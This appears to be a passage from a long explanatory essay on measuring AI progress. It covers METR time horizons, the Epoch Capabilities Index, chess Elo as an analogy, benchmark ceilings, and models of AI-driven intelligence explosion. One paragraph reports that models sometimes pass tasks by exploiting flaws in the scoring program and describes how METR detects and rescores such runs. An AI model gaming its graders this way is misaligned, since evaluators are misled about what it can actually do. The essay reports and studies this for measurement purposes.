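"Base" is the ability a model gets from its general training, and "reasoning" is the boost from training it to reason. Each follows its own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The reasoning term is zero for models without such training. Because the components multiply, a new one can keep the product growing as an old one levels off, and the product can look exponential for years. Ge and colleagues place the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Without another breakthrough of similar size, the horizon then levels off.

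This model also forecast too little growth. Its projection stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026. Continuing that trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives roughly 4 hours for February 2026 and 6 hours for July. Opus 4.6 was above 4 hours in February even at the lower end of its interval. METR's trend was too low by the same amount, so the miss is evidence against slow growth in general, not only against the sigmoid.

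Growth may or may not level off after July 2026. In Ge and colleagues' model, base ability is nearly flat, so the time horizon can at most about double after the reasoning component's inflection point, which puts the ceiling near 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, already had a time horizon of about 16 hours. Ge and colleagues could have set the ceiling too low and still be right that progress comes in waves.

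They also prove a theorem about products of sigmoids, but it fits the recent data less well than they suggest. The theorem covers a simplified model in which every component grows from the start, so percentage growth is fastest at the beginning and slows as each component levels off. The doubling time can therefore only lengthen, whereas the doubling time METR measured shortened after 2024. The fitted model allows for this shortening because its reasoning component starts growing only with the first reasoning models. Explaining another speed-up would require another component, and the model does not predict when one will arrive.

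### Few long tasks, and mostly software

METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those. No task is longer than 30 hours. To locate the point of 50% success, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and the best models now complete many of the longest ones.

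Because there are so few long tasks, reasonable choices of method change the estimated horizon a lot. The horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR leaves out the tasks it has published. Most of that drop comes from a few machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 improved greatly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks.

Errors in task length also inflate the top estimates. About 80% of METR's estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value, and METR is more likely to have overestimated the tasks that appear longest. A rough correction lowers the horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes with only the unpublished tasks. Even at the lowest of these figures, horizons doubled about every 143 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, five times as often as under Moore's law.

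Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Their decisions affect the horizon most where the curve of success rate against task length is flat. If counting such runs as failures lowered the success rate of Opus 4.6 on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 45%, and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would fall from 12 hours to about 8.5.

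The tasks also differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the small and unrepresentative group of people whom METR timed, and lists ways the tasks are unrealistic: a program can score every task, none involves dealing with other people or AI agents, and few penalize mistakes or limit resources. METR reports that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

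METR's newest release, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), partly addresses these objections. It evaluates public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

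Horizons measured on real work are shorter but also rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon is therefore probably between two and three hours, far below the 12 hours or more on METR's tasks. But agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so their horizon at that success rate more than doubled in seven months.

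Success depends on the kind of task as much as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data and finds that the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR's trend and Naam's finding could both be correct, because a model can improve quickly at tasks it sometimes completes while remaining unreliable at shorter ones.

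### Horizons as a skill rating

An exponential rise in task length does not require an exponential rise in skill. In a model proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, a long task is a chain of short steps, each with the same risk of failure. An AI with a 99% success rate per step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. Raising that rate to 99.5% doubles the length to 138 steps.

Hilton proposed another model, in which a task is as hard as its hardest step. Longer tasks have more steps and are therefore more likely to include a very hard one. Let a task of length n consist of n difficulties drawn at random from some fixed distribution. Let a model's skill be the highest of m draws from the same distribution. The model succeeds if its highest draw beats the task's. The highest of all m + n draws is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance of success is

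p = m / (m + n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ln m − ln n)))

This is METR's curve with β equal to 1, where m is the model's 50% horizon. A model with m = 8 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of length 8, 80% of the time on tasks of length 2 and 20% of the time on tasks of length 32.

The formula depends only on the difference between ln m and ln n, just as the expected result of a chess game depends on the difference between the players' ratings. Each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount to the model's rating, ln m. If the horizon doubles at fixed intervals, the rating rises in a straight line, so a gap that grows exponentially in hours grows only linearly in rating points. If the pace really did increase in 2024, the line would still become steeper at that point.

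Both models predict steeper curves than METR has measured. Ord's model puts the 50% horizon at 3.1 times the 80% horizon and Hilton's puts it at 4 times, but METR's measurements give ratios of 5.5 for GPT-5 and about 10 for Opus 4.6. Errors in estimated task lengths flatten the measured curves and could account for some of the difference. Tasks of the same length also differ in ways neither model includes, such as whether the AI was trained on similar problems.

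## Benchmark scores and skill ratings

Chess has the longest record of machines and people rated on the same scale of skill. In a 2018 post for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten noted that the ratings of chess programs had risen in an almost straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power had grown exponentially and chess algorithms had improved at a similar rate. He concluded that exponential growth in the inputs had produced only linear growth in skill.

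### Ratings and odds in chess

Chess uses the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, and a draw counts as half a win, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%. Dividing A's expected score by B's gives A's odds, which have a simpler formula:

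odds = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400)

Every 100 points of rating difference multiplies the odds of winning by 1.78, for beginners and champions alike, so in this sense a point has the same size everywhere on the scale.

Suppose a program gains 60 points a year on an opponent who never improves.

| Year | Lead in rating points | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −240 | 1/4 | 20% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
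| 8 | 240 | 4 | 80% |
| 12 | 480 | 16 | 94% |
| 16 | 720 | 63 | 98% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially, and the expected score follows an S-curve and levels off. The odds grow by a factor of 1.41 a year, which happens to be the pace of Moore's law.

Felten called Elo "the natural measure" of chess skill. One reason to agree is that the best programs now almost never lose to people, so their odds of winning are close to infinite, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. On the other hand, it makes sense to say that odds have doubled because they have a true zero, a player who always loses, which Elo ratings lack.

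Felten used the chess record to dispute the mathematician I. J. Good's claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. If designing machines is like playing chess, he argued, a machine's rate of improvement might be proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence, I:

dI/dt ∝ log I, so that I grows roughly like T × log T

This is barely super-linear. When T doubles from 100 to 200, I grows 2.3-fold, compared with 2-fold for a straight line. Felten found such diminishing returns very plausible but didn't claim to know that they apply. The logarithm in his equation comes from measuring chess skill in Elo points. When skill is measured in odds of winning, the same programs turned exponential inputs into exponential output, and an equation based on odds would give much faster growth.

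### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends the idea behind Elo to tests. It treats a benchmark as an opponent with a fixed strength, and predicts a model's score from the difference between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope, α, is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. Going from 88% to 95% is therefore the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%. The slope differs between benchmarks, and on a benchmark with a steep slope, scores go from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over a small range of capability.

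Nobody knows these values in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them all together from the scores. A benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. Models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks. If one model has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another has scores on 2 and 3, they can be compared through benchmark 2. Chains of shared benchmarks link GPT-4 to models from 2026, even though the newer models get nearly everything right on many of the old ones.

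The formula uses only the difference C − D, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave its predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores have meaning, so these scores don't imply that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

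In theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI warns that other quantities need not rise in proportion to the index. For example, when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Points per year can be compared with Moore's law only through a conversion like this. At 5 points per doubling, 14 points a year equal 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is more than five times as often as under Moore's law.

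The index covers only models, so it has no human value H. If H is fixed, the gap A − H grows by as many points a year as the best model's score, A. A straight line on the ECI chart therefore means the gap grows linearly in points, even though the same progress is exponential when measured in hours of work.

### A step up in 2024

The line has become steeper over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. The 90% intervals are 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the penalty for extra parameters. The analysis did not test a curve that accelerates smoothly.

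Epoch AI's update, with data up to September 2026, fits a separate line to reasoning models. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The two lines are also 4.7 points apart at that date, which is about nine months of progress at the older rate. The earlier analysis used connected lines, which cannot show a jump, and this may be why it put the bend five months before reasoning models existed.

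After one earlier increase in pace, the record score on the index rose steadily from September 2024 to June 2026. It went from 136.6 with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year. If progress had kept accelerating, the second rate would have been clearly higher than the first.

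The newest scores may depart from the September trend. Globaia, a website that republishes the index, gives the record as 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page about that model, lists a best score of 173 but doesn't name the model that achieved it. Extending the September trend to mid-November gives 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, so both scores are at or near the top of that interval.

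Each new batch of results changes the whole fit, including the scores of old models, so mixing editions of the index would make the rise look steeper than it was. GPT-5.2 had 152.0 points in the first of these analyses, 153.3 in the September table and 155 on its own page. The rise from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to a score of 173 eleven months later is 23 points a year with the oldest of these figures and 20 with the newest. The start of the series has a similar problem. Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122 in March 2023, but in the September table the March version has 126 and the June 2023 version has 122.

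Anthropic's models appear to have sped up a second time. According to Globaia's summary of a November 2026 METR report, they gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year since. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, which adapts Epoch AI's method and adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable with the public scores. Including other companies' models reduces the speed-up from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold.

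The public scores suggest that part of Anthropic's gain was catching up. In September 2025 its best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 3 points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 held the record. Anthropic's best score rose 15.6 points in that time, while the record rose 12.5.

Changes in the tests could also explain part of the 2024 step. Around that time, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are trained for. Adding such tests shifts the meaning of "general capability" towards what the new models do best. The newer benchmarks also have steeper slopes on average. The index can separate the effect of steeper tests from that of faster-improving models only by assuming that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same shape, and real benchmarks fit that curve with varying accuracy.

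### An index that grows more slowly than Moore's law

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, built a different index, which combines results from 8,858 task and dataset pairs much as a stock index combines share prices. It rises when a model sets a new record on one of these benchmarks or when researchers introduce a new one, and it gives more weight to benchmarks that attract more entries. The index has doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, or grown by 26% to 32% a year, compared with 41% a year under Moore's law.

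To explain the slower growth, Douglas and Verstyuk treat research as production with two inputs:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is research output, K the stock of computing power, L the number of people working in the field and A a productivity factor. The exponents come from the accounts of American research organizations, where pay makes up about 80% of the value produced, and were not fitted to the AI data. With an exponent of 0.2, doubling the computing power raises output by only 15%. If computing power doubles every two years, that growth alone doubles output every ten years, and the numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled about that often.

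Benchmark results improved faster than this. Douglas and Verstyuk think one reason is that AI took a growing share of all computing power. Nvidia's revenue rose from the equivalent of 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If the computing power used for AI doubled every six months, as training compute did, instead of every two years, output would double every 2.5 years under the same formula, in line with the index.

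The index partly measures how busy researchers are, because publishing a new test raises it even if no model has improved. The fit also uses only 14 yearly values, so it is weak evidence that AI capability grows more slowly than Moore's law.

The paper includes chess among the measures that double every 2.5 to 3 years, which seems to contradict Felten's straight line. The figure presumably refers to odds or something similar, because a raw rating of 2,000 that doubled every three years would reach an impossible 64,000 after 15 years. Odds that double every 2.5 to 3 years would add a steady 40 to 48 rating points a year, so both descriptions can be true of the same programs.

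### Human baselines

A human score on a test depends on who takes it. Test designers may recruit members of the public, specialists or the best performers they can find, and these groups' scores can be far apart. In chess, a good club player has a rating of around 1,800 and a world champion around 2,800. Programs that gain 40 to 48 points a year take 21 to 25 years to go from the first level to the second. During those years they are stronger than a good club player but weaker than a world champion, so whether they have passed humans depends on which players they are compared with.

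Between 2023 and 2026, leading models overtook human experts on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics, software engineering and structured medical diagnosis. They have also come close to human scores in using websites, computers and command lines. Globaia reports that the best models' scores on four tests of such work and of cybersecurity rose from 1–20% in 2024 to 66–93%.

All of these tasks have clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. People are still clearly better at working reliably on long projects, solving truly new problems, judging what they do and don't know, learning from a few examples and acting in the physical world. High benchmark scores can also overstate a model's usefulness, because some test questions end up in training data and developers often run the tests themselves.

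The human lead in physical tasks may be shrinking. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor. As in chess, the size of the improvement depends on the scale used. The score rose 2.4-fold, the failure rate fell by about half, and the odds of success rose 4.9-fold.

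### Tests with a maximum score

A test with a maximum score of 100% cannot show a gap that keeps widening. If people score 90%, a model can lead them by at most 10 points, or a ratio of 1.11. The test can show a model catching up at an increasing rate, but after that its scores must level off, even if the model is improving faster than ever.

Scores can flatten quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% less than seven months after Opus 4.5 came out. Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100%, so this tier cannot measure further progress.

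The ECI avoids a fixed maximum only as long as people keep writing harder tests. Its formula treats a score of 100% as infinite capability, so a model with a perfect score on one test can get a finite rating only if it makes mistakes on others.

Elo ratings have no maximum either, so the gap in points can keep growing, but once it is large enough, games against people can no longer confirm its size. A person's expected score against a program rated 1,000 points higher is 0.3%, or about one draw in 160 games. Stronger programs have to be rated from games against other programs.

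### Whether capability fits on one line

Chess has a single outcome, so it is reasonable to rank players on one scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that intelligence in general can be ranked this way. They point out that a chart of exponentially growing intelligence has intelligence on its vertical axis, which presupposes that all minds can be ranked from least to most intelligent.

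They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Reducing this to one number requires listing the goals and environments and weighting each, and they see no neutral way to choose the weights. One formula might give a system 3.56, and another equally plausible one might give a very different result. They also object to using human level as a reference point, because people have repeatedly moved it after machines reached it, as with chess, and because it favors what humans are good at. Humans are poor at holding many items in mind at once, for example, and can't detect electric fields in water.

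The usual reply is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so one shared factor accounts for most of the variation in scores. Epoch AI is confident that the ECI tracks such a factor, but finds it hard to interpret. This is a good answer for comparing the overall strength of two models or measuring how fast the best ones are improving.

It is a weaker answer for the gap between models and people, because the factor comes from comparing language models with one another, and they resemble each other in design and training data. IQ scores summarize human test results for a similar reason, but a number that predicts other abilities within one group may not do so in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, and that nobody takes this as proof of human-level general intelligence.

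Even among models, a single score doesn't show how widely their relative performance varies between tests. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 a score of 155 and Claude Opus 4.5 a 152, but on the hardest tier of FrontierMath GPT-5.2 got 32% and Opus 4.5 got 5%. According to figures in Hindustan Times, Claude Fable 5.2 beats Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 8.7 points on a coding test but loses to it by 2.5 points on a test of business tasks.

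Ranking models correctly does not determine how far apart they are in capability. The distances between models on the ECI depend on the S-curve in its formula, and a curve of another shape could fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. Claims that capability grows linearly or exponentially therefore depend on a choice of scale that benchmark data alone cannot determine.

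The 2024 speed-up depends less on the choice of scale. Smoothly stretching the scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a bend by the same factor, so the pace still nearly doubles at that point. The steady rate of 15 points a year since then could become an acceleration or a slowdown on another scale.

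## Models in which AI speeds up its own progress

People did nearly all the research behind the trends measured since 2012. If AI systems took over that work, every improvement in AI would also improve the systems doing the research, and progress could be faster than any hardware trend. This feedback is the main theoretical reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth.

### The speed argument

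The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a simple version of the argument in 1985, and Yudkowsky condensed it to a few lines in 1996. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems of equal ability then take over, running on the computers they design. After two years the computers are twice as fast, so the AI systems also work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months.

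2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The tenth doubling takes less than a day and a half, and computing speed exceeds any finite limit before the end of the fourth year. Marcus Hutter quotes Yudkowsky's version in *Can Intelligence Explode?* and considers this argument the most compelling one for a singularity. He adds that Moore's law would then imply its own breakdown, through acceleration rather than the usually expected slowdown.

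The AI engineers need two years of their own working time for every doubling, as human engineers did. Growth is therefore exponential in working time and faster than exponential only in calendar time.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, repeats the calculation with an 18-month doubling and gets a total of three years. He doesn't take the number literally, but he thinks it hints at something important. Engineers working at human speed produced the progress described by Moore's law, so faster engineers should improve chips faster. He once asked Kurzweil why his chart continued Moore's law unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer has a billion times the power of a brain. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky sees no reason why the two rates should match.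 He finds it hard to believe that minds a million times faster than ours, which could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, would still take 18 months to design the next chip.

Hanson objected that nobody can observe the quantities in this argument, such as how hard a chip is to improve. He preferred to extrapolate from earlier changes in the rate of economic growth. By his figures, as quoted by Hutter, the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years with farming and every 15 years since industrialization. Hanson expected another such change to shorten the doubling time to between a week and a month. In his account, growth was exponential in each period and faster than in the last, so AI would also bring a new fixed doubling time. This history includes so few transitions that it is weak evidence about what happens when the workers themselves speed up.

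### Faster thought and greater intelligence

Hutter uses a thought experiment to distinguish speed from intelligence. If a simulated world and everyone in it ran twice as fast, the inhabitants would notice only that the world outside seemed slower. If only the inhabitants sped up, they would have more time to think about each observation but would learn less in each hour of thought. Their decisions should improve, though perhaps only up to a limit.

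Some tasks have a limit on how well they can be done. A perfect tic-tac-toe player never loses, and more speed can't improve on that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, although no computer can search far enough to find it. Hutter imagines a chess program whose skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the time t, so it reaches perfection at t = 1 without any explosion. Measured as 1/(1 − t) instead, the same program's skill becomes infinite at t = 1, even though its play is the same.

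Hutter's preferred measure of general intelligence, which averages performance over all possible environments, also has a maximum. He doubts that people are close to that maximum but cannot rule it out. The speed argument is therefore a better guide to the gap in computing speed than to the gap in intelligence.

### The growth equation

Models of self-improvement often use a single equation:

dA/dt = k × A^p

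A is the level of AI, k is a constant, and p expresses how strongly the present level affects the rate of progress. Starting from A = 1, the solution for any p other than 1 is

A(t) = (1 + (1 − p) × k × t)^(1/(1 − p))

If p is below 1, A grows more slowly than an exponential. It grows linearly when p is 0 and roughly with the square of time when p is 1/2. If p equals 1, A grows exponentially, as e^(kt). If p is above 1, the expression in the outer brackets shrinks to zero at t = 1/((p − 1) × k), and A becomes infinite.

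In this table k is 0.347 per year, so in each case A starts out growing at the pace of Moore's law.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 3.26 |
| 2.8 | 2.21 | 2.64 | 2.78 | 34 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 32 | 70 | infinite at year 2.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,024 | 135,000 | |

The speed argument corresponds to p = 2. In the equation, A becomes infinite after 2.9 years instead of 4 because the engineers benefit from every small gain immediately rather than after each doubling. With p = 1.1, A becomes infinite after 29 years, but it stays within 3% of the plain exponential for the first two years. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two curves.

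The claim that growth becomes infinite at a finite date depends less on the choice of scale than the weaker claims do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that if A becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. The exception is a scale with a maximum, such as success rate. A model that never failed at tasks like METR's would have an infinite time horizon but a success rate of 100%, and it could still lack abilities that those tasks don't test, such as continual learning.

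Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose AI researchers share ideas, so that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number. That number then follows the double exponential that Kendiukhov links to Kurzweil. A quantity that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would also never reach infinity if the pattern continued. Rising growth rates therefore don't show that a singularity is coming.

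### A model based on processor speed

Kendiukhov combined two versions of the equation into a forecast. In the 2020 model, A is processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, and I is the human level, set at 100 times the performance of 2019 computers.

dA/dt = k × I × A while people do the engineering

dA/dt = k × A² once A has reached I and AI takes over

A takes 10 years to reach I and another 2.2 years to become infinite, so the singularity comes about 12 years after 2019.

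Processor performance has turned out to be a poor measure of engineering ability. The model's human level is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Colossus 2 has about 150 times that in 16-bit arithmetic, yet people still direct AI research. Kendiukhov anticipated this problem and called the 12 years a lower bound.

The date also depends on the exponent p. If A grows at the same rate just before and just after AI takes over, the final phase lasts 2.2 years with p = 2, 4.3 years with p = 1.5, and 22 years with p = 1.1. Researchers cannot estimate p from data from the human phase, because the engineers' ability hardly changes during that phase.

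A more basic weakness is that, in the model, constant human effort doubles processor performance every 18 months forever. Yudkowsky notes that Intel kept up Moore's law by investing exponentially more money and researcher hours. Because the model omits this growing investment, its AI engineers have an easier task than human engineers ever had.

Kendiukhov also added random shocks. In one set of simulations without shocks, A exploded after about 25 periods. With shocks, it exploded after 25 to 200 periods, and in some runs it had not exploded after 200. Strong shocks could also make an accelerating path look like an ordinary exponential, which is another reason a straight line on a logarithmic chart does not rule out acceleration.

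### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

An AI can work on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more work. Whether self-improvement takes off depends on whether each round of improvement lets the AI do enough extra work to achieve the next. Yudkowsky calls these gains returns on cognitive reinvestment.

He illustrates this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died out.

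Self-improvement would barely accelerate if returns were logarithmic. An AI that invested 1,000 units of work would gain 6.908 units, and adding those to its effort would raise the next gain only to 6.915. This could happen if most problems require searching an exponentially large number of possibilities. In chess, for example, exponential increases in inputs have brought linear gains in rating.

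Yudkowsky's main evidence on the other side comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more evolution. Human brains are also only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, but humans achieve far more than four times as much. Chips also support this side, because computing power doubled faster than the investment needed to improve it.

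These comparisons are suggestive, but the evolutionary one assumes that the two steps were similar gains in intelligence, and no accepted scale shows that they were. Yudkowsky also lists less favorable cases. The number of scientific papers grows exponentially, but he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concludes that no single law covers all these cases and that researchers should model the causes behind each curve. He claims that his own view yields only qualitative predictions.

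### How much research each doubling takes

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) frames the question so that researchers can estimate the answer. It considers AI that can do all AI research on a fixed stock of computers, so that progress can come only from better software.

In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers the later doublings need.

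| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if the number triples | Months | Papers needed, if it rises by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In this model, progress slows down if the number of papers needed triples each time. If the number rises by half, progress accelerates and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Doubling is the threshold between slowing and accelerating, and it produces exponential growth.

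Eth and Davidson express this as r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Since AI does the research and its labor grows in proportion to A, their condition translates into the growth equation:

p = 2 − 1/r

The speed argument assumes that research never gets harder, which makes r infinite and p equal to 2. Diminishing returns lower both.

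Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold within a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and software would become infinitely good after 81 days. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to stop the process well before that point.

They estimate r by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. For algorithms in general, efficiency improved by a median of 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7%, which gives an r of 4. The other figures come from more careful analyses by Epoch AI.

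| Field | r | p |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 | 1.38 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 | 1.71 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | 1.75 |

Most of these values are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. For image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant, the range is 0.8 to 2.4. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated a value of 1.9 for language models, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2.

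Eth and Davidson then allow for gains that these figures leave out, such as new abilities and better ways of using a finished model, and arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4. This allowance is a judgment, and so is using headcounts to measure research effort, since the average quality of researchers may have changed as the field grew.

### Fixed computing power for experiments

All these estimates come from periods when researchers had growing computing power. Some of the progress attributed to their effort may have come from running more and larger experiments. They may also have found the easiest improvements at each new scale, which AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of computers could not do.

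Forethought gives reasons why the obstacle may be less severe than it looks. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also catch errors before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Even so, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, a range in which progress could either fizzle or explode.

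Later evidence makes the low end more plausible. In Gundlach and Fogelson's experiments, scale-independent gains from better algorithms were only about 9% a year. Research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If compute were fixed and only the scale-independent gains continued, r would be about 0.1, and progress would fizzle quickly. That is probably too pessimistic, because AI researchers could look for improvements suited to the computers they have.

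### Tasks that only people can do

Eth and Davidson's condition applies once AI can do all AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI, examines the period before that. Tadepalli divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, because many copies of a weak system may not match one strong researcher.

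Capability, α, is the share of tasks AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. If computing power for AI labor were unlimited, L human researchers could still produce no more than

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. It is 0 if extra work doesn't help at all, and Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61.

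| Share of tasks AI can do | Most research possible, σ = 0 | Most research possible, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times human output | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 134,000 times |

Capability alone is not enough either. If AI learns to do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more work. An explosion therefore requires capability and efficiency to both improve fast enough, and the slower of the two determines its speed.

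Tadepalli measures capability growth by the increase in METR's time horizon since 2023, and attributes 46% of that increase to better software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the research that AI could not yet do. Together, these figures imply that each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the limit set by human tasks about 11-fold, which is more than the doubling required for an explosion.

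Efficiency is much closer to the threshold for an explosion. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown 2.4-fold, so r is 1.07, just above the threshold. In Eth and Davidson's version of the equation, this gives a p of about 1.07, and efficiency that starts out growing 2.5-fold a year would become infinite in about 17 years. An initial jump in speed can matter more than the acceleration that follows. If automation first cut the doubling time to a month, as Eth and Davidson think possible, efficiency would become infinite in less than two years.

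Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws. When efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of draws, none produced an explosion; when it was in the fastest fifth, 85% did. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

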